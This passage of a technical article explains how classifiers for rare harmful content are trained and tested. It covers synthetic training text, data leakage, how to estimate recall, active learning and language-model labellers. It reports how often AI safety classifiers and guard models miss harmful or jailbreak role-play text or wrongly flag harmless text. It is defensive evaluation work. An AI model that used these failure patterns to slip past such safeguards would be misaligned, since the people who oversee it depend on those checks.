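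Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used the same kind of generated training text but put an activation probe in front of a larger classifier. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then combines their scores. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs. In December 2025, the team ran it on live traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

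The 0.05% refusal rate is much lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the new design may not be the main reason. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of user traffic. Even at 0.05%, if one query in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of refusals would be correct. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, although the team had set all their thresholds to give the same refusal rate on WildChat. Even with a low average refusal rate, most mistaken refusals can therefore fall on chemists and biologists.

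User traffic can't be used to measure how many real harmful requests these systems miss, because it contains too few of them and nobody has labelled them. The evidence on recall comes from prompts the researchers created and from attempts by people paid to obtain harmful answers. Language models graded most of those results.

### Why some detectors transferred better

The detectors transferred best when the language model already represented the distinction and the generated examples were needed only to locate it. This explains why 80 examples were nearly enough for high-stakes situations, while a word-frequency classifier did poorly with thousands. It also fits with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that their probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of their generated conversations.

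Transfer was worse when the generated text left out a kind of conversation or imitated it badly. Gaps in the harmful examples led to missed cases, and gaps in the harmless examples led to false alarms. A probe trained without examples of a certain way of disobeying instructions often failed to recognise it. The chemical weapons classifiers were trained on few examples of advanced but harmless chemistry, and they blocked a quarter of such questions.

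All three projects also used real or independently collected conversations, though not as training examples of the target category. McKenzie and colleagues chose their probe design by its results on development data from four of the six test sources. Checkervarty used conversations from the test sources to decide when to stop training. Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds on WildChat. Setting a threshold this way requires real harmless conversations but no harmful ones. An engineer can usually get harmless ones from ordinary traffic, so a lack of real threats is no reason to set the threshold on generated text.

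## How can such a classifier be tested before it is relied on?

A team can set a threshold with harmless texts alone, but it needs real texts from the rare class to measure recall. Teams that generate training examples usually do so because they have few real ones. If they test on generated cases, public benchmarks or variants of texts they already have instead, the scores tend to be too high.

### Tests on generated text

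A generated test set usually comes from the same model and prompts as the training set. It therefore has the same overused words and typical lengths, and lacks the same kinds of threat. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that a model may overfit the characteristics of augmented data, and that nobody can detect this if the test set also contains augmented data.

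Many researchers still test their classifiers on synthetic text. The survey of synthetic clinical text by Apartsin and Aperstein includes 13 of their own case studies, and only the one on medication questions was tested on real text. Another, which sorted patients' messages by clinical risk, reported 99.7% accuracy on cases written by GPT-4o. A third found that training on ambulance reports with simulated transcription errors raised macro-F1 by 6.6 points for choosing a care area and 10.6 points for choosing a specialty. The test reports were also synthetic, so the gains may not hold for errors in real radio traffic.

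According to Apartsin and Aperstein, the most decisive evidence comes from training a classifier on synthetic text and testing it on real text. They also list two intermediate tests, one on text from a different generator and one on text that people wrote for the purpose. Either could expose a classifier that relies on the style of the model that generated its training text. However, threats that people write on request may differ from real ones.

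### Tests from familiar sources

Independently collected test texts can also mislead if they come from the same datasets as the training texts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, but fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training and used for testing. The share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, ROC-AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

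Several datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. This is the source shortcut again, and it was easy to learn, since a separate probe identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the six datasets that have an official test portion.

| Dataset | Contents | Tested on its official test portion | Tested with the whole dataset left out of training |
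|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | Malicious only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron | Harmless only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| qualifire | Both | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| jayavibhav | Both | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| deepset | Both | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | Both | 97.9% | 96.7% |

For the Enron emails, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Fomin tried seven remedies, including class balancing and reweighting, and none closed the gap.

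Part of the fall in ROC-AUC may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose best thresholds varied widely. But an engineer who applies an old threshold to a new source of text has the same problem. Fomin also cautions that the test understates the gap if the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it doesn't measure how well the detector handles people who try to evade it.

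A reserved test set can reveal similar failures. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English. On the Russian test set used during development, the model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless chatbot replies. On a set put aside and used only once, it wrongly flagged 40 of 71, or 56%. Those replies continued role-plays that users had started in order to get round a chatbot's safety rules, so 56% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but it does show a problem that the development set had not revealed.

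### Leakage through generated examples

If a team generates variants of its texts before splitting the data, a test text may be closely related to a training text, as also happens when SMOTE runs before the split. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, measured this overlap in a collection of 262,276 Reddit texts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. Of these, 113,081 had been made by deleting some words from real posts or replacing them with synonyms. After a random split, 50.2% of the test texts shared an original post with at least one training text. For schizophrenia, where 500 posts had become 35,000 texts, the share was 100%.

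Removing near-duplicates didn't solve the problem. A search for shared word sequences flagged 29.1% of the test texts, but 30.0% of the rest were still related to a training text. These shares are approximate because the dataset doesn't record which post each variant came from, so Boulila and colleagues had to infer it from similarity. They then split the original posts into training and test sets and kept only the variants of the training posts.

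In a study by Hammad and Rababah, a similar correction reportedly lowered macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), the F1 of classifiers that detect vulnerable code rose almost linearly with the share of the test set that the researchers added to the training data. That experiment used exact copies, and looser paraphrases may inflate scores less.

Leakage affects more of the generated texts when each prompt contains several real examples. In Timoneda's synthetic imputation, each prompt includes five real texts. If a team generates first and then moves a fifth of the real texts to the test set, about two-thirds of the generated texts will have had at least one test text in their prompt. Deleting those would discard most of the generated data.

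Similarity searches can also miss translations. At least 27.1% of the Russian prompt-injection test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* overlapped with the training corpus, partly because the developers had used some texts from the same source to make disguised variants. The guard caught all but 4 of the 4,417 attacks. The English version consists of translations of the same attacks, but the search found only 0.07% overlap because it compares words within one language. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes that paraphrased and translated test items can go undetected and still inflate scores. Its own test uses events from after the models' training data ended. A team can similarly test on messages written after its generator's training data ended, since that data may include older public test sets.

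### How many real cases does a test need?

With $n$ real texts from the rare class and a true recall of $R$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

Estimating a recall of 90% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 138 real cases. At 0.04% prevalence, a random sample would need about 345,000 messages to contain that many real cases. One person labelling 1,000 messages a day would take 345 days. A margin of two points would require about 864 real cases and 2.2 million messages.

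The other measures require much less labeling. With 10,000 random messages, a team can estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. By labeling 1,000 randomly chosen flagged texts, it can estimate a precision of 3.5% to within about 1.1 points.

A small class can also account for most of the gain in an average score. Boulila and colleagues' best combination of three models beat their best single model by 0.021 in macro-F1, but 71% of that gain came from the schizophrenia class, which had only 75 test posts.

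A perfect result on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a classifier catches all 30 real cases in a test. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of seeing no misses would be $(1-m)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is 9.5%. True recall could therefore still be about 90%. In general, solving $(1-m)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$m \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of 99% recall, a classifier would have to catch about 300 real cases without missing one.

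### Sampling by score

A team can find more real cases with the same amount of labelling by sampling high-scored texts more often and correcting for this afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scored items in the sample. With the same labelling budget, sampling by views and risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

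Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to its probability of selection, $p_i$. Pinterest uses these weights to estimate prevalence, but they also give an estimate of recall:

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged real cases}} 1/p_i}{\sum_{\text{all real cases}} 1/p_i}.$$

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used a related method, stratified sampling, to estimate the recall of moderation on Reddit.

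The method can miss real cases among texts with low scores. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million messages, 400 of which are real cases. It misses 40 of them, of which 30 might score just below the threshold and 10 very low.

| Score | Messages | Real cases | Messages labelled | Real cases expected in sample | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
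| Above the threshold | 10,356 | 360 | 2,000 | 70 | 5.2 |
| Just below it | 50,000 | 30 | 5,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Low | 939,644 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 188 |

The team labels 12,000 messages instead of 345,000. In about 19 of 20 such samples, it would find no real case among the low-scored messages and, if the other two counts were exact, estimate recall at 92%. In the other sample, it would find one low-scored case, which would count as 188 and lower the estimate to 62%. Although the estimated number of missed cases is correct on average, it is far off in almost any single sample.

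Finding no real cases in a sample of low-scored messages is weak evidence of high recall. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the low-scored messages could still be real cases. That is about 560 messages, which would put recall at 38%. To rule out more than ten missed cases, reviewers would have to read about 280,000 low-scored messages and find none. A second detector that works differently could help choose which of these messages to read, as long as every message still has a known chance of being selected.

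Favoring high-scoring texts too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself, because a few items then had enormous weights. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which uses weighted sampling to estimate F-scores, notes that neural networks trained on rare categories are often poorly calibrated, so their scores may be a poor guide to which texts to sample.

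Labelling mistakes distort estimated recall most when each sampled message represents many others. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless messages as real cases, the low-scored sample would contain about five false cases. Each would count as 188 missed cases, and estimated recall would fall below 30%. Before accepting an unexpected rise in an estimate, Pinterest has experts check the positive labels that influence it most. A team measuring recall should do the same.

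### A test procedure

These problems suggest the following order of work:

1. **Split the real texts before generating anything.** Keep reposts, messages from one author and replies in one thread on the same side of the split. Show the generator only training texts.
2. **Keep the test set real.** Draw it from the traffic that the classifier will screen, ideally from a later period, and keep part of it unused until the classifier is final. If the training data come from several sources, also test with each source left out.
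3. **Train simpler classifiers on the same real texts.** One should use class weights, and another should use the untreated data with a tuned threshold. A third, trained on copied examples, shows whether the generated text adds anything beyond repetition.
4. **Recalibrate on a random sample of real traffic.** If that contains too few real cases, use a sample drawn by score, with its weights.
5. **Compare the classifiers at the same number of flags.** Choose the thresholds on validation data, so that none of them gains recall just by flagging more.
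6. **Report recall with its margin of error, the false positive rate, and precision at the expected prevalence.** Give precision for a few other plausible prevalences too, and separate results for important sub-types and dialects.

The comparison in step 5 also needs many real cases. Suppose the test set has 138, and the classifier trained with generated text finds 12 that the class-weighted classifier misses but misses 5 that the class-weighted classifier finds. Its recall is about five percentage points higher, but two equally good classifiers would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in seven.

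Recalibration can correct inflated probabilities, and a new threshold can correct a badly placed cutoff, but neither can fix a faulty ranking, such as one caused by generator shift. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s ranking was weak on one English test set, where its ROC-AUC was 0.888, compared with 0.985 on a Russian one. Choosing the best threshold for each of three development sets, including the English one, raised macro-F1 by at most 0.003. On the Russian chatbot replies alone, the cutoff was badly placed, and a different threshold raised macro-F1 by 0.061.

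Recalibration can make a classifier's calibration worse if the sample differs from the text the classifier will be used on. Boulila and colleagues' combined model was slightly underconfident on posts like its training data, but overconfident on a separate collection of Reddit posts. A correction fitted to the first set would have raised the model's confidence and made it even more overconfident on the Reddit posts.

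### When generated test cases are useful

Generated cases are good for finding faults but can't establish how common those faults are. In *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model divided self-harm and medical advice into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searched for published sources and extracted details such as countries and affected groups. The prompts used to generate test queries included these topics and details.

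One guard model classified 56.35% of the generated self-harm queries as safe, compared with 13.69% of queries from a human-written dataset. The generated queries had to be relevant to self-harm but not necessarily dangerous, and some were written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals. A guard model should arguably classify many of those as safe, so the 56.35% is not a miss rate.

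The failure rate also depends on how the queries are made. When Rashid and colleagues added the third level of topics, the same chatbots' average share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 13.76% to 16.47%. A language model rated the replies, and human reviewers found errors in 8.57% of 700 sampled cases.

The method is more useful for diagnosis. Each query has a recorded topic, country and user group, so engineers can see where failures cluster and then look for similar real messages. They can also write pairs that differ in a single detail, to check whether a classifier relies on a word such as "emergency". If a person confirms that a generated threat is realistic and correctly labelled, the classifier is at fault for missing it. Catching it is much weaker evidence that the classifier works, especially if the same generator wrote the training examples.

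### After release

Test results go out of date. Precision falls if the category becomes rarer, recall can fall when new slang appears, and the false positive rate can rise when more people write with AI.

Reviewers' ordinary decisions on flagged texts are enough to track precision, but tracking recall requires new samples of unflagged texts. The score used to choose those samples can become less accurate. In another simulation by Dobi and colleagues, when the score deteriorated severely, the prevalence estimate stayed almost unbiased but its confidence interval widened by 63%, so a team would need more labels to make it as narrow as before. The labelling can drift too, particularly if a language model does it and its provider updates the model. Pinterest therefore keeps comparing its model's labels with human ones.

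Some services don't allow staff to read users' messages, so staff can't label them to check a classifier. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether another model could estimate a guard model's errors without new labels, using three guard models and 13 public datasets and leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The weakest guard was right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether that guard's decisions were right 84% of the time.

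The estimates were better at ranking doubtful decisions than at measuring overall accuracy. Among the models that gave probabilities, even the best had an average calibration error of about 21 percentage points, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading these probabilities as accuracy in production. For a rare category, an error that large would make the accuracy estimate almost useless, because even a guard that never flags anything is nearly always right. The ranking could still help choose which decisions to send to a stronger model for checking, if the service's privacy rules allow it.

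## When is it better to find real examples?

An engineer could spend money and effort on finding real threats instead of generating them. Real examples have no generator shift, but random sampling finds them very slowly. *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2018) reports experiments on training classifiers for rare classes, assuming that people charge 3 cents to label a text and 15 cents to find or write a rare-class example. At those prices, labelling random texts is cheaper only if more than a fifth of them belong to the rare class. At 0.04% prevalence, each example found this way costs $75. Language models have since made writing examples far cheaper, so looking for real ones is competitive only with a better search method than random sampling.

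### OpenAI's 2022 study

Markov and colleagues built such a search for OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022. Classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer, and only 0.04% of sampled prompts included self-harm. The team repeated three steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information and score every text with the latest classifier.
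2. Select some texts at random, some with a high score for any category, and some with a score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Combine the selections, limit the share of any large group with similar metadata, have people label the texts, and retrain.

The test of the loop started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. Each round scored 500,000 texts from real traffic and added about 2,000 of them to the training set. For comparison, a second classifier got the same number of randomly chosen texts.

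| Category | Share of random texts | Share of texts chosen by the loop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |

The ratio of 22 is imprecise, because 0.03% of about 6,000 random texts is only two cases. But compared with random sampling, the loop found at least ten times as many cases in each of the eight categories and improved the classifier more. At 3 cents a label, a self-harm example would cost about $1.60 instead of $33.

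The team also used generated text, because they had few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence to start from. GPT-3 wrote examples from templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and people labelled the results. The team later generated more examples for sub-categories that were still scarce after several rounds.

They also used synthetic text to stop the classifier from labelling the phrase "black women" as hateful, as earlier versions had. They created 69,000 examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful if the subject is an ethnic group and harmless if it is a blanket. PR-AUC for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But the classifier got worse when they generated twice as many examples as there were labelled training texts and assumed that each example matched its prompt.

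The most obvious difference between the two sets is the quality of the labels. A template fixes the label of every sentence made from it, whereas a model may not write what the prompt requests. In *PersonaHate*, at most about 28% of the texts written from hostile prompts were hateful. The templates also taught a specific contrast by using the same insult with both kinds of subject. Finally, the curated set was added to about 90,000 public texts that didn't resemble OpenAI's traffic, while the uncurated one was added to a large set of well-labelled data, where it had less room to help and could do more harm. Markov and colleagues suspect that label noise caused the harm, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Later work supports more than one of them. *LionGuard 2* reports better results from discarding texts with disputed labels, and several studies have found that generated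 text helps less as real examples accumulate.

Real text helped much more than either synthetic set. The next table gives PR-AUC on OpenAI's own traffic, averaged over three training runs.

| Category | Public texts | Public texts and 100,000 unlabelled real texts | Public texts and 69,000 synthetic texts | The same, plus 60,000 labelled real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
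| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

For the second column, the team penalised the classifier for computing features that differed between public texts and real traffic. This method needs no new labels, and it helped more than the synthetic texts for every category in the table except hate, which the templates targeted. The scores for the rarest categories may be imprecise, because the validation set had about 5,500 texts and a random sample of that size would contain only two to five cases of self-harm.

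### The cold start

OpenAI's loop is a form of active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the next texts to label. Active learning has a cold-start problem because, if the training data contains no threats, nothing in it would make the classifier uncertain about one. Suppose the rare class is a short interval covering 0.04% of a line. Finding the first point inside it takes about 2,500 random labels on average. After that, each label can halve the range where one end of the interval could be.

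People can get past this stage by searching for rare examples. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied web pages that advertisers want to avoid, such as hate speech, with prevalences from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. They compared searching with uncertainty sampling, which labels the texts closest to the classifier's boundary. When the common class was 10,000 times as large as the rare one, neither uncertainty sampling nor random sampling reliably found a single rare example in 10,000 labels. On newsgroup posts with a ratio of about 80 to 1, searching was worthwhile as long as one search cost less than about eight labels. They could get several hundred rare pages at about twice the price of labelling the same number of pages.

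However, they simulated the search by drawing random examples from each class, whereas real searchers find only what they think to look for. Lin and colleagues ran a harder test with news headlines that crowd workers had found on the web. At the highest imbalance, 999 to 1, uncertainty sampling alone learned nothing. Searching alone did well only when the imbalance was high. The most reliable method kept switching to whichever source was supplying rare examples at the lowest cost.

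In their experiments, labelling the texts that the classifier scored as most likely to be in the rare class worked less well than labelling uncertain ones, apparently because early classifiers are too inaccurate to identify likely cases. Paying people 10 cents to edit a rare example into a near-miss from the other class (a hard negative) was never the best use of money. A language model can write hard negatives for much less, so this last result may no longer hold.

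Similarity search starts from a few known examples and retrieves the unlabelled ones with the closest embeddings. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, tested it on images, beginning with five examples of each concept. In a pool of 640,000 images where each concept made up 0.1–0.2%, they found 74% of the examples by labelling 2,000 images. Random sampling would have found about 0.3%. On a larger collection with rarer concepts, recall was 35%. The method worked best for concepts that form tight clusters, such as monster trucks, and less well for scattered ones, such as "electric blue". It would therefore probably work better for threats with stock phrasing than for veiled threats.

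Even with some examples to start from, active learning can keep refining its initial decision boundary and never explore elsewhere. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) addresses this by retrieving the neighbours of labelled examples from every class in each round and choosing what to label next only from those neighbours. This produced better classifiers and more balanced training sets than competing methods, and often cut running time from hours to minutes.

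### Real texts in the wrong proportions

Selected examples are real, but they may not be typical. A classifier that recognises plain threats better than coded ones will select mostly plain ones, whether it is searching real text or checking the labels of generated text. Training on that selection can produce a classifier that misses coded threats, much as training on generated threats can. Attenberg and Provost say keyword filters are worse, because they are less flexible than human searchers and because teams often apply them to the test data too.

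Part of this bias is easier to correct than generator shift. If an engineer samples texts by score, weighting each one by the inverse of its selection probability restores the natural proportions on average, as it does for a test set. This works only if every text had a chance of being selected, which is one reason to keep choosing some texts at random. Texts that a person finds with a search engine have no known selection probability, so they can't be weighted this way. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports simulations in which such a search can supply a classifier's first examples without making it generalise worse, but selective sampling biases estimates of its performance.

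### Searching with a language model

A language model can also help choose what people label. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply a large pretrained model's probabilities by those of the small classifier being trained. They accept the large model's label when the combined prediction is confident and send uncertain examples to people. They report saving more than half the annotation cost, but their results on text don't support this. In ten comparisons of test accuracy on questions, news and film reviews, the method came first only once. The large model labelled these texts poorly, with a balanced accuracy of only 54% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. On one set of images, where the large model was right 80% of the time, the method clearly beat the alternatives.

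Google has reported better results when experts label some of the data, according to joejoe1313 (2025) in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model labels a large pool of texts, clustering finds where texts with opposite labels overlap, and experts label only those texts. This reportedly cut training data by a factor of up to 10,000 with no loss of quality.

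### A written policy instead of training examples

A language model can also classify text using a written policy in its prompt, without training examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the output as the probability that a text violates the policy, so an engineer still has to choose a threshold using validation data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the main advantage is that developers can revise the policy without retraining.

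OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss-safeguard models on the public test set from the 2022 study, and both had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for the much larger GPT-5. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Running the models on all traffic is also slow and takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its internal version checks. Even so, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

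*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general language models and guard models on the same items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the precision of five of the general models, calculated with the formula for precision.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 91.3% | 18.6% | 4.7% |
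| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 80.6% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 75.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 45.9% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 92.3% | 84.8% | 1.1% |

The model that is most accurate on balanced data has less than half the precision of GPT-4.1 mini when harm is rare. All five models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and some of the harmless items were written to look harmful, so a current model should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. Guard models had lower false positive rates and better calibration, but several missed more harm of the kinds their documentation doesn't cover.

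All six main general models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one constant, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. But Hu fitted the constant on balanced items, so the probabilities would still need the prior correction in real traffic.

Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't solve the problem of hard negatives either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Guard models were not consistently better or worse than general ones, and even models that recognised reclaimed use reasonably well tended to rate it as hateful. The guard model WildGuard had an F1 of zero for identifying reclaimed use.

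An engineer with a few dozen real cases can put them in the prompt instead of training on them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models the five past decisions most similar to each new text. One model, Jev, generally became better at telling harmful from harmless content and at choosing the right rule. The other, Laya, often just flagged more or fewer texts. Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which texts to send to human reviewers, but it was not consistently calibrated. *Case as Judge* (2026), whose method also compares new texts with a library of past cases, notes that results depend on the library's accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness. Models are therefore still likely to struggle with kinds of threat missing from the library.

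Even combinations of many models perform poorly on difficult rare classes. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, won all four parts of a competition to detect harmful German posts by having nine language-model classifiers vote, chosen because they tended to make different mistakes. Their macro-F1 ranged from 89.6% on the easiest part to 54.8% on the hardest.

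### Language models as labellers

It is often cheaper to have a large model label real text once and train a small classifier on the labels. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which several models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained only on those labels did about as well as ones trained on expert labels, and 5–9% better than the labelling models themselves. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) uses a large model in place of the human labeller in an active-learning loop.

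Using a model to label real text is riskier when the class is rare. If a model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate labels random traffic at 0.04% prevalence, only 3.5% of its positive labels are correct, and a small classifier trained on those labels learns the class mostly from false positives. If a search first raises the share of real cases to 10%, 91% of the same model's positive labels are correct.

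Google's filter for offensive pairings of search queries and ads uses both steps. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) started with a small set of ads that people had labelled offensive. They linked ads with similar images and landing pages, and spread the "offensive" label along these links to find more borderline cases. People labelled several thousand of the resulting query-ad pairs to train a version of Gemini, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast classifier. Oversampling had improved the previous classifier only slightly, and often amplified mistakes in its few positive labels.

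In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false positive rate. Google changed the data, the labels and the classifier's design together, so the test doesn't show how much the search contributed. The team used another Gemini model to evaluate the results. It may make some of the same mistakes as the first one, though the team gave it a different design to reduce that risk.

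Labelling everything with a large model can still cost too much. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) grouped similar ads, had a language model review one from each group and applied its decision to the rest. With text, this method could give the same label to a threat and a harmless message that resembles it.

### Privacy and the people who read

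To find real examples, someone has to read private messages, many of them disturbing. As a rough estimate based on figures from Markov and colleagues, reviewers would need to read about 111,000 random messages to collect 100 self-harm texts, or 5,400 chosen by the loop. The loop is therefore much better for users' privacy. It also reduces the number of harmful texts of any kind that reviewers read, from about 3,800 to 2,200. But about 40% of the selected messages are harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones, so a reviewer who reads 500 texts a day would see about 200 harmful ones instead of 17. However, Kumar and colleagues report that reviewers struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is harmless.

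Using generated text does more to protect privacy than to protect reviewers from reading harmful material. Generated text can replace most of the private messages in a training set, although prompts that contain real examples still expose those messages to the generator, which may copy details from them. But people also have to read generated threats to check the labels, as they did at OpenAI. Having a language model do most of the checking would reduce reviewers' exposure more than switching from real to generated text would.

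Privacy also limits what outsiders can verify. For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI withheld the test set that contained user traffic and instead released one made from public web pages and generated text. The F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from that public set, so it doesn't measure how well the models work on users' messages.
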